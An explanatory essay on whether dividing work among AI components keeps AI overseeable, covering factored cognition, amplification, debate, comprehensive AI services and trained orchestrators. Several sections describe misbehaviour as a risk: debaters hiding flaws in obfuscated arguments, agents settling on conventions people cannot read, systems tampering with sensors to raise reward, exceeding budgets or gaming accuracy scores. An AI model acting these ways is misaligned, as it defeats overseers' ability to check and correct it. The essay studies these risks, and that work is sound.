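# Factored cognition, comprehensive AI services and models trained to delegate: does splitting up work still make AI safer?

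## From hand-written task plans to models that delegate

Two proposals in AI safety rely on decomposition, which means dividing a task into subtasks and combining their results into an answer. Factored cognition, an idea from the researcher Paul Christiano and the research organisation Ought, holds that sophisticated reasoning can be split into many small, mostly independent tasks, each of which someone can check. Comprehensive AI services is Eric Drexler's model of a future in which general AI capability comes from many task-focused services rather than from one agent. Christiano, Ought and Drexler all expected AI to be easier to oversee if its work was divided into narrow, bounded parts.

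In the early experiments with factored cognition, people decided how to split each task. Since 2025, developers have been training models to do this themselves. A model receives a task, starts copies of itself or of other models, gives each one a piece and combines the results. It is an open question whether the safety advantages people hoped to get by dividing the work themselves remain when a trained model divides it.

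### Basic terms

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. A scaffold is ordinary code that controls when the model runs, what text it receives and which tools it can use. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs repeatedly, with tools such as web search and some freedom over what to do next. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

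The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning as a way to improve a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. This training produces a policy, a mapping from what the model sees to what it does. Developers choose the tasks and rewards, but they don't write the policy by hand. Training adjusts the model's weights, and the weights determine the policy.

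Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only, and process supervision is feedback on the steps of the work. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trusting a process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood the modules and the deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go from rewards, is the opposite case. Its developers trained it end to end, which means that the result of the whole task set the reward for every decision that led to it. One of its three networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but with this kind of training it need not represent anything a person would recognise as the game.

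### Forty drug trials, reviewed five ways

Suppose a reviewer has 40 published trials of one drug and must decide whether each trial used a placebo and whether the drug works. A placebo is given to the comparison group and mimics the drug without its active ingredient, ideally so well that participants cannot tell which they got. Beating a convincing placebo is better evidence that a drug works than beating no treatment.

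In the most controlled version, people plan everything. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task, and Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, wrote a recipe for the placebo question. It processes each paper in two branches. In the first, the program has the model compare paragraphs in pairs to find those most relevant to the trial's arms (the groups that get different treatments). The model then names the arms, describes them, and judges whether any looks like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in. In the second branch, the model judges from each paragraph separately whether the trial used a placebo, and fixed rules merge the answers. If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the branch's answer is no; otherwise, one paragraph that indicates a placebo is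 enough for a yes.

On 48 trials that the team had held back for testing, the recipe classified 98% correctly. The baseline, which picked the single most relevant paragraph and answered from it, got 71%. That gap is weak evidence for decomposition as such, since a simple keyword search got 94%. The more interesting result is that the intermediate steps showed why the baseline failed. All 14 trials it got wrong did have a placebo, and each time the selection step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. After the team rewrote the procedure, the log showed that almost all of the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph questions. The branch about trial arms added almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo arm, it also flagged that participants might see through the placebo. It did this even for a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in which the placebo came in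 identical bottles. For the full 40-trial review, people would add steps that extract each trial's results and a rule for weighing them.

In a looser arrangement, people write a scaffold that runs one instance of a model per paper, with a prompt that asks for the placebo verdict and the result in a stated format. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an experimental tool that works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the tool reads a spreadsheet, starts one worker per row, holds each worker to a time limit, and marks the row with an error if the worker never reports. With one trial per row, this is nearly the same as the 40-trial review. People still decide that each trial gets one worker and what that worker must return, but the model decides how to read the paper, including which sections to open and when to stop.

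People can also let a model write the outline. An orchestrator is a model instance that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent is an instance that the orchestrator starts to do one subtask in its own context. Given 40 papers and no plan, an orchestrator might start one subagent per paper, or eight with five papers each, or one group to look for placebos and another to extract results. In the *SwarmBench* (2026) definition, the orchestrator decides during the run which subagents to create, and sets each one's role, underlying model, tools and local context.

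*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to decide whether, when and how to run work in parallel. Its subagents were capable models taken from earlier points in the same model's training, and they were frozen, meaning that this stage of training did not change them. The result is learned decomposition, a way of dividing work that comes from training rather than from an instruction.

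If the orchestrator and subagents train together, a reward for the right verdict on the drug changes how a subagent reads a paper and words its report, as well as what the orchestrator does with the report. Kimi Team deliberately avoided this. A right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs, so it is hard to know which to reward, and the training tends to be unstable. Other groups do train them together, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys several such methods, including one in which a single model learns both roles. People could lose control over the language the agents use with each other. An orchestrator with frozen subagents has to write instructions that an ordinary model can follow. Joint training weakens that constraint, so the orchestrator and subagents could settle on conventions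 that improve the score but are harder for people to read.

In the remaining arrangement, one model takes the papers into one context, reasons through them and gives a verdict without delegating. Any division of the work happens inside its chain of thought. This is the natural baseline for the other four, because delegation adds no safety if it is no easier to oversee than a single model working alone. Reppert and colleagues tried a small version in which they put as much of each paper as would fit into one prompt, and got 69%. They also considered it a serious weakness that they could not tell which part of the paper an answer was based on. Their model's window held about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, for prompt and answer together. Kimi K2.5 was trained on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, enough for a good share of the 40 papers at once, so one practical reason for splitting the work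 in 2022 is now much weaker.

| Arrangement | Who splits the work | Who sets what each part receives and returns | Who combines the results | What a reward for the final verdict would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | People | People | People, through fixed rules | Nothing |
| Prompted model in a fixed scaffold | People | People; the model chooses how to do each part | People, through code or a prompt | Nothing |
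| Trained orchestrator, frozen subagents | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, in terms the subagents already understand | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Orchestrator and subagents trained together | The orchestrator | Both, through habits that training shapes | The orchestrator | Both |
| One model in one context | The model, within its own reasoning | No separate parts exist | The model | The model |

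Whether a programmer writes the plan or a model delegates, people set the task, the available tools, the spending limits and, where there is training, the reward. Zhang divides the remaining decisions into five: when to start a subagent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. In a hand-written plan, the programmer makes all five in advance. With an orchestrator, we can look for them in the orchestration trace, which records who started whom, what each agent received, did and returned, and how the results were combined. Training has covered the five decisions unevenly. In a curated pool of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop.

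### Four promised benefits

The recipe shows most plainly what people hoped to gain from decomposition. There are four separate promises in it:

- The work leaves a readable record. A reviewer who doubts the verdict on one trial can open the log, find the question that went wrong and read the answer.
- The parts have bounds. A call that reads one paragraph and returns "yes", "no" or "unclear" has little information and almost no room to do anything else.
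- Safe parts make a safe whole. If every step is trustworthy and the rules for combining the steps are sound, people can trust the verdict as well.
- No agent pursues an overall goal. The program produces a verdict on the drug, but no component in it is working towards one verdict or the other.

Ought and Christiano leaned mostly on steps that people can check, Drexler on services with bounded tasks and resources.

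All four promises are easiest to defend when people chose the split for reasons they could state. Ought had already argued that a system could divide its own work and remain process-based, provided that people supervise the dividing as they would any other step: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." In the same essay, Ought warned about end-to-end training, in which developers start with a meaningful decomposition and tune the parts to raise a score for the whole. This "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them separately.

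An orchestrator that learns from final results looks closer to the warning than to the hope. But the warning is a prediction about training, and it could hold for only some of the four promises. A subagent might keep its narrow task while its report becomes harder to interpret, or the record might stay legible while the system as a whole pursues something nobody asked for. The question of whether training preserves the benefits of decomposition therefore needs a separate answer for each promise.

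### Delegation in current products

Delegation by models is now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI offers developers a multi-agent mode, still in beta, for GPT-6.2 Astra and several other recent models. When a developer turns it on, a root agent can start subagents, send them messages, wait for them or interrupt them, and it writes the final answer. By default, three subagents can run at once, with no fixed limit on the total number created or on how many layers deep they go. All of them run the same model with the same tools, so they are not narrow specialists. The developer can see which agent started which, but the messages between agents, including each new subagent's assignment, are shown only in encrypted form. OpenAI recommends a single agent for developers who require a fixed, deterministic sequence of steps.

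Anthropic builds subagents into its coding agent, Claude Code, and Claude delegates to them when a task matches their description. One of them, Explore, searches a codebase and has no permission to edit files. A subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary, which keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation. Users can also define their own subagents and restrict which tools they can use, so subagents can be more tightly limited in Claude Code than in OpenAI's multi-agent mode.

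With dynamic workflows, which Anthropic makes available on all its paid plans, Claude goes further and writes a script that coordinates the subagents. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude building its own harness, or scaffold, to fit the task. One session can run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The script is again a recipe, but now the model writes it. A person can still read and rerun it, which keeps part of the appeal of recipes. Anthropic still treats agent teams, in which Claude splits up a project and coordinates several sessions that communicate with each other, as experimental and leaves them off by default.

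Companies also differ in how much of the choice to delegate they leave to the user. According to OpenAI's mid-2026 guide to Codex, the agent starts subagents only when explicitly asked, and by default those subagents cannot start others. OpenAI's newer multi-agent mode lets the developer forbid unrequested delegation or tell the model to delegate whenever it would help.

Developers have only partly disclosed how much of this behaviour comes from training. Zhang found in May 2026 that Moonshot had published how it trains its orchestrator. Zhang also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had documented how Codex and Claude Code delegate, but had not disclosed whether they use reinforcement learning to train the delegation itself. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, can run up to 300 subagents over 4,000 coordinated steps, well beyond what open academic work has evaluated. Direct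 evidence about learned decomposition therefore comes mainly from Moonshot's reports and from much smaller academic systems.

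## Factored cognition: the argument for small, checkable steps

Factored cognition began with Ought asking whether a group of people could solve a hard problem through "small and mostly context-free contributions" from members who never see the whole problem. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, was presenting the idea to AI safety researchers by spring 2018.

Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you've never heard of. You will probably fail. But suppose you can also hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each get 15 minutes but, from your point of view, reply instantly. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every copy can call on 100 more, the next layer has 10,000 copies and the one after that has a million. Which problems could you and your copies solve together?

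Factored cognition is linked to AI through training data. A model can learn to imitate how people deliberate only if someone has recorded them doing it. The only concrete way Ought knew to make such a record was to have people deliberate by taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. Once a model has learned those small actions, a program can apply the model repeatedly.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

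In the idealised version, *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If someone asks whether a drug works, Hugh might give each of 40 trials to a copy, and each copy might ask further copies about single paragraphs. The questions have to get smaller on the way down, because if every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, nobody would ever answer it.

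Christiano considered HCH his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems. He didn't know whether a practical imitation of it could match the abilities of the AI underneath. He also expected that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect his interests. A reader asked what ten levels of people could do with a day and ten queries each. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. The tree contains over a billion days of work, but the reader pointed out that nobody in it could become fluent in calculus in one day.

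Nobody can run such a tree for every question, so Christiano's plan was to train a model to imitate it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a procedure that works like this for the question of which of two public transport designs is better:

1. A person splits the question into subquestions, such as what each design costs, whom it serves and what could go wrong.
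2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers. This is amplification, since the person and the copies together can do more than one copy alone.
3. Training adjusts the model to predict the combined answer directly from the original question, without any helpers. This is distillation.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved model as the helper.

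At first, the model answers at random and the person can only handle questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those simple answers. With its help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

The person supplies the goal, because there is no formula for scoring a transport system and it would take about ten years to see how a real one turned out. The standard for a good design is implicit in how the person weighs cost against usefulness, and the hope is that the model learns those value judgments as it becomes more capable.

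Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to apply a fixed shuffle of 64 items repeatedly. To find where an item ends up after 16 shuffles, the procedure splits the question in two, first finding where the item is after eight shuffles and then where eight more take it. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the true answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, so these experiments don't show whether people can split messier questions.

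### The safety argument

The case for factored cognition as a safety method rests on four premises:

- Hard work can be factored. People can divide most of the tasks they care about into pieces that need little time and little background.
- Each piece is small enough for a person to judge.
- A piece that lacks the wider context cannot carry a hidden plan.
- Feedback on the steps avoids the pressures that come with rewarding results.

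Ought argues for the last of these most directly. Developers can't write down an objective like "don't cause side effects we'd dislike if we understood them", so they reward a proxy, which doesn't fully separate good results from results that merely look good. A sufficiently capable system will eventually raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the work. If people instead understand each component's role and have reasons to think it fills that role well, the way the system is built might prevent this problem.

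Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular reader. The procedure is to search for studies, check each against the same criteria (was it a randomised trial, and were the participants similar to the reader?), discard those that fail and summarise the rest. It doesn't depend on finding out years later whether the supplements helped, so there is no final score to game. For the same reason, Ought thought the approach could help with long-range questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over decades, where results arrive too late to train on.

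This is a good argument against rewarding results, but it depends heavily on people being able to judge the pieces. A reward for steps that look right is also a proxy, and a model can learn to produce steps that only look right. The written steps may also not be the model's real reasons for its answer, a problem that experiments on faithfulness address. Commercial pressure also favors rewarding results. Ought concedes that developers can almost always do better on any one measure by training the whole system end to end, and that systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

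### Can people split hard work this finely?

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a public collection of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 hours of combined work, the 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

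On some puzzles, players spent much of their turn reading what earlier players had tried. The longest chain had 41 players, and it probably failed because of a one-line bug that nobody found in ten minutes. The relay went better when someone had left a clear step that the next player could do without understanding the whole puzzle. That's what factored cognition would predict, but most players didn't manage to leave such a step.

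The result is weaker evidence than it looks. 48 hours spread evenly over 40 puzzles is only 72 minutes each, and 15 of the puzzles had at most five players. Ought made no rigorous comparison with solo work, and the players had little practice. A relay also differs from Hugh's tree, because each player inherits all the unfinished work so far instead of one self-contained subquestion.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked in a company could have predicted the outcome. He describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, in what he presented as a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions, not his considered view. Defenders of HCH say that copies of one person would have no office politics. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are already trying to help, and that organisations struggle because coordination and good interfaces between pieces of work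 are scarce. For example, he expects a business owner who knows contract law to get a better contract than an owner who knows what they want but relies on a lawyer for the law. People have had centuries, and plenty of financial reasons, to fix this, and they haven't. He adds that for AI safety, factoring has to work on the large majority of problems, so a few successes don't help much.

An engineer who agreed with him gave an example from hardware design. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is a different algorithm, and nobody will see that unless one person understands both.

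Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had predicted before anyone played that a hard puzzle would take over 50 times longer in ten-minute turns, so the relay's failure didn't change his view much. He expects AI copies to do better than offices for several reasons. The copies can share a goal. They can also all use an elaborate protocol that a developer works out once, whereas a company has to train each employee. And the tree of subquestions grows exponentially, so 100 rounds of amplification, with each question split in two, approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols but said that, if so much depends on them, people should be testing them on humans now. He didn't find the tree's size persuasive, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

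Wei Dai, also a frequent critic of HCH, thought Wentworth was too quick to apply lessons from human institutions. Economists mostly explain waste in organisations by assuming that their members want different things. Wentworth replied that startups he had worked at, with about 20 people who shared a goal, still had coordination problems.

The best answer to Wentworth was already in the work of Christiano and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require splitting up work to be efficient. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from, and the next round starts from a better model. But the gains have to continue round after round on problems that people care about, and the toy experiments can't show that they will.

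Wentworth mainly objects that factored cognition isn't useful enough. If he's right, developers won't use it for hard problems and will reward results instead, even though factored cognition isn't dangerous in itself. Orchestrators have since split up some real work successfully. But their subagents may read whole papers or search whole codebases, and the safety argument relies on much smaller steps.

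### Can people judge a step without seeing the rest?

Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgments.

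Without any evidence, participants guessed right on only 20 of 51 claims. With full trees, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true. But it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and its overall accuracy was 69%. This figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought picked the cut-offs after seeing the data. With another reasonable cut-off, accuracy fell to 59%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

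One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotes used the words "kids" and "brats" for the characters, but the reviewer meant that they were immature twenty-somethings. Their age was clear from remarks scattered through the review, but not from any short quote. Nine false claims got through with that second cut-off. In eight of them, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight, individual steps were still too complex.

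The experiment shows that withholding context, which is supposed to make steps safe by keeping the worker from seeing the big picture, also keeps the judge from seeing it. This makes irony, missing evidence and misleading emphasis hard to spot. Ought hoped that larger trees and written rebuttals would help but hadn't yet tried them.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, each 99% reliable, and a single mistake makes it wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 95% chance, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

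Checking and repetition help a lot under favourable assumptions. The table compares four cases. In the second, a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes, never rejects correct work, and sends each rejected step back until a version passes. In the third, three independent workers do each step and the majority answer is used. The fourth is the same as the third, except that half of the mistakes have a shared cause that leads all three workers to get the step wrong.

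| How each step gets done | Mistakes per step | All 100 steps right | All 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| One attempt plus a checker | 0.1% | 90% | 36% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |
| Majority of three, half of mistakes shared | 0.5% | 60% | 0.6% |

The main worry is shared mistakes, since three copies of one model are likely to misread an ironic sentence in the same way. Ought's judges disagreed widely, but they also leaned towards believing claims, and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. A majority vote among people with the same bias only makes the wrong answer look more secure. Ought's best results came from a setting that gave the most sceptical judge of each step something close to a veto.

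Much also depends on how the steps combine. A majority vote over many pieces of evidence can absorb errors that would invalidate a chain of deductions. Suppose 27 of 40 drug trials are favourable and the verdict goes with the majority. A reviewer would have to misread at least seven of those 27 to lose the majority. If the reviewer reads each trial correctly 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of that is below one in a hundred million.

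### Flaws that nobody can find

The mistakes so far have been accidental, but the problem gets harder if someone deliberately builds an argument whose flaw is almost impossible to locate. Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes, also an AI safety researcher, ran into this while testing debate, a related proposal in which two AIs argue and a human judge decides between them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can't write everything out, because an argument that is short enough for an AI can be impossibly long once every step has to make sense to a human. So the debaters break the claim into parts, pick one, break that up too, and follow a single path down to something the judge can check.

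Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A fast test can show that a huge number has factors without revealing what they are, and finding them can be practically impossible. A dishonest debater can divide the range of possible factors into 100 intervals and claim that each one contains no factors. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which. If the number is the product of two primes, at most two intervals contain a factor, so an opponent who picks an interval blindly has at least a 98% chance of choosing a true claim. The dishonest debater can then divide that interval in the same way.

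A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could do something similar for every physics question they studied. To defend an answer, a debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After enough rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has several substantial false claims to argue from, none of which stands out.

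Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew less than half of the tree for each honest physics argument and already had around 30 nodes. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident at the ends of the branches to side with the honest debater, a level Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They expected the same limit to apply to amplification. An expert can be right because of long experience, and there may be no argument short enough for a layperson to follow step by step.

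*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed reply. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues into that subclaim until a human judges the last step, and the prover earns more for exposing larger errors in the estimator's probabilities.

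A dishonest prover might hide one false subclaim among ten without knowing which it is. The estimator can then give each a one-in-ten chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only a tenth, and will earn little. If the prover does the same thing one level down, the error is at most a hundredth. To earn more, the prover has to know where the estimates are wrong, and a debater who relies on obfuscation doesn't know this.

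The drawback is that an estimator can also cast a little doubt on every part of an honest prover's correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-answer has at most probability ε of being changed, in any pattern, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. A smaller ρ is therefore better. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. For a claim that rests directly on 100 steps, all of which must be right, ρ is 100.

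They also assume that the prover can answer every subquestion in its own decomposition. Under both assumptions, an honest prover earns an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error term. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. The method therefore errs on the side of safety by rejecting fragile arguments, including correct ones.

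The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims. An earlier version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three coauthors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above. The result is entirely theoretical. It shows that obfuscation doesn't defeat every scheme for dividing up arguments, but someone still has to show that stable decompositions exist for the questions people most need to check.

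### What a narrow view rules out

Ought argues that the danger is greatest when a model can hide extensive knowledge from people, and that limited computation and memory make this less likely. This is a weaker claim than the premise that a worker without the wider context cannot carry a hidden plan. Ought's claim is plausible for one call to a model. It's less clear for a large tree of calls to the same model, since the copies share whatever tendencies training gave them.

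Harm can also occur without a plan, even if every copy is doing its honest best. Wentworth describes a copy deep in the tree who ignores the question and sends back a persuasive argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. Other copies pass it up if it persuades them, whether or not it's true. In an exponentially large tree, even rare messages of this kind will turn up, and the most persuasive ones travel furthest. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* raised a similar worry, that the tree might settle on an answer that brainwashes Hugh into repeating it. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, Hugh's character alone doesn't determine what the tree will answer, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

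A person might catch such a message by reading the whole log, but the tree was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Distillation throws the tree away

In Christiano's version of the proposal, people split questions into subquestions to produce answers for the model to learn from, and the model learns to give those answers directly. Christiano and colleagues write that the hierarchical decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", so the proposal doesn't offer a record of how the finished model works. The model may reach its answers in a completely different way, including by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues want this flexibility because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. Even during training, nobody builds the full tree of subquestions. In each round, people split a question once, and the model answers the subquestions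 directly, using what it has learned so far.

The transcripts from training still exist, with each question, its subquestions and their answers, but they only show how the teacher reached an answer, not how the student does. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore adds a safeguard to the version in which a model learns by imitation. Each time the training target changes, the person oversees the newly trained model with help from the model itself. The person has to examine the trained model directly because it no longer contains a tree of subquestions to read.

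So the worry that training will turn a readable division of labour back into one opaque model dates from the original proposal. Ought's recipes avoid this by keeping the steps in place when the system runs. Amplification distils the steps into one model, which is meant to learn to give the answer a person would reach after consulting helpers. An orchestrator trained on final results delegates visibly while it runs, but its reward didn't depend on anyone judging the steps.

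## Comprehensive AI services: the argument for bounded services

Factored cognition only works if people can judge small steps of reasoning. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) requires less of people, because a service can be opaque and know a great deal about the world as long as its job is bounded. A bounded service does one task with a fixed amount of resources, delivers the result and stops.

Eric Drexler developed the idea between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions in the AI safety community. Those discussions often assumed that advanced AI would arrive as artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of a single agent, which would improve itself until it surpassed people at everything and might then pursue its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people want the work such an agent could do, and that there are safer ways to get it done.

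### How a collection can be general

Drexler defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Typical services "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In a glossary entry based on a summary of Drexler's report, Sotala (2020) counts even agents trained by reinforcement learning as services if they work in separate episodes.

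An AI service can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. Translation is the standard example. An ideal translator would know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, but it only takes in and outputs text, and it has no goal beyond the passage it is translating.

No single service has to do everything. Each covers a group of similar tasks, like a tile on a map of possible tasks. A new request goes to the nearest suitable service. If there is none, a different kind of service trains or builds a system to handle the request. The first client waits longer and pays more, but the new system is then available for similar requests. Drexler (2019) put the idea as a slogan in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". On this view, general intelligence is the ability to keep producing new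 services on request, and it belongs to the whole collection.

For the review of 40 drug trials, a coordinating service might call on other services to find the papers, read them and do the statistics. If six of the trials were in Japanese and no existing service could read them well enough, a development service would adapt a translator to medical Japanese. No single system would need to be good at every part of the work.

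CAIS allows for systems that learn to divide up work, as well as for division by people. Drexler pointed to a Google translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts", small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts developed their own specialities during training, in odd details of grammar and meaning. Drexler expected the incentives for this kind of delegation to grow as tasks became broader. However, the experts in that system exchanged numbers rather than instructions that a person could read.

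### Progress without a self-improving agent

The obvious objection is that somebody has to build all these services, and that the best builder would be an AI that improves itself. Drexler's answer is a short argument:

- Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research, a little at a time.

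This doesn't require one system to do all of the research or to rewrite itself. Inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips are different jobs, and none requires universal competence. One service can propose a design, another can train it and another can test it. The resulting system may then help with the next round, so the technology improves recursively without any system improving itself.

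In this world, development services can still supply agents as products to clients who want systems that act on their own. Drexler uses self-driving cars to explain why the agent doesn't also have to be the learner. A thousand cars can gather driving experience a thousand times as fast as one car. The manufacturer can pool that experience, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. If the manufacturer promptly fixes each new error, the average car has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever encountering that error. A car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete, so manufacturers would have a commercial reason to keep development separate from use even if nobody cared about safety.

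Drexler also thought that human oversight need not slow the research down, because people can set objectives and watch for trouble without taking part in each step. He considered this safe because basic research produces algorithms and tools, which have no direct effect on the world until someone builds an application. His argument is less reassuring if the researchers are AI agents that run code on large computer systems, because a mistake during the research can do damage before there is any application to test.

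### A forecast and a safety claim

CAIS combines a forecast with a safety claim. The forecast is that AI will develop as a growing collection of services, because it already does and because building from specialised, testable parts is good engineering. The safety claim is that systems built this way are easier to direct than a general agent. Drexler describes the model in his slides as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thinks it fortunate that the expected path is also the safer one, because developers are more likely to follow safety advice that matches what they already planned to do.

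But either claim could be true without the other. The economy might fill up with bounded services whose interactions cause disasters. Or bounded services might be safer but developers might build general agents anyway, in which case CAIS would still be good advice despite being wrong as a prediction.

Drexler still thought it likely that someone would build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because advanced services would make them easier to build and many people want to build them. But he expected that very capable services would come first, or easily could, and that there would be little practical reason to go further. Anyone who did build a dangerous agent would then release it into a world that already had equally capable systems for security and advice.

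### Why services might be easier to direct

The safety claim rests on several premises, and the most basic is that useful tasks have limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. In an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies with another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a very small goal, such as translating a page, for which acquiring resources would be a waste of time.

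Researchers had worried that an AI given a large task, such as curing cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler thinks it's strange to treat curing cancer as one task. Medical research consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biology, reviewing proposals and allocating funding. Regulators and ethics rules already require human oversight of the dangerous parts. The 40-trial review would be one of thousands of these jobs.

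Setting limits on that review still takes some care. "Find out whether the drug works" has no natural end, because more evidence always helps, so a system with that assignment would have a reason to contact patients or arrange another trial. A bounded assignment would be "Read these 40 papers, spend no more than this much, and report what they show", but it ends there only if "the evidence is unclear" is an acceptable report. If the client rewards only firm verdicts, the system has a reason to try to exceed its budget whenever the papers disagree.

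Drexler's next premise is that strong optimisation makes a system narrower. He points out that a race car, built for speed, can't carry a busload of passengers. Abilities that don't help with the task add to a system's cost, so a developer who optimises hard for both quality and cost will remove them. Well-optimised parts, he says, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". People in AI safety often treat optimisation as the source of danger instead, since a system under heavy pressure to achieve something may find destructive ways to achieve it.

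This holds only if the objective has limits and the developer also penalises resource use and side effects. For the drug review, the developer would have to score a reader on both accuracy and resource use, and continue until it could do little except read trials. A reward for correct verdicts alone favours anything that raises accuracy, including looking up someone else's published review of the same drug. The comparison with vehicles also assumes that the designer starts from scratch. A developer who starts from a general language model already has a system with many other abilities, and giving it a narrow assignment removes none of them. Developers would need experiments to find out whether it stays within its assignment anyway.

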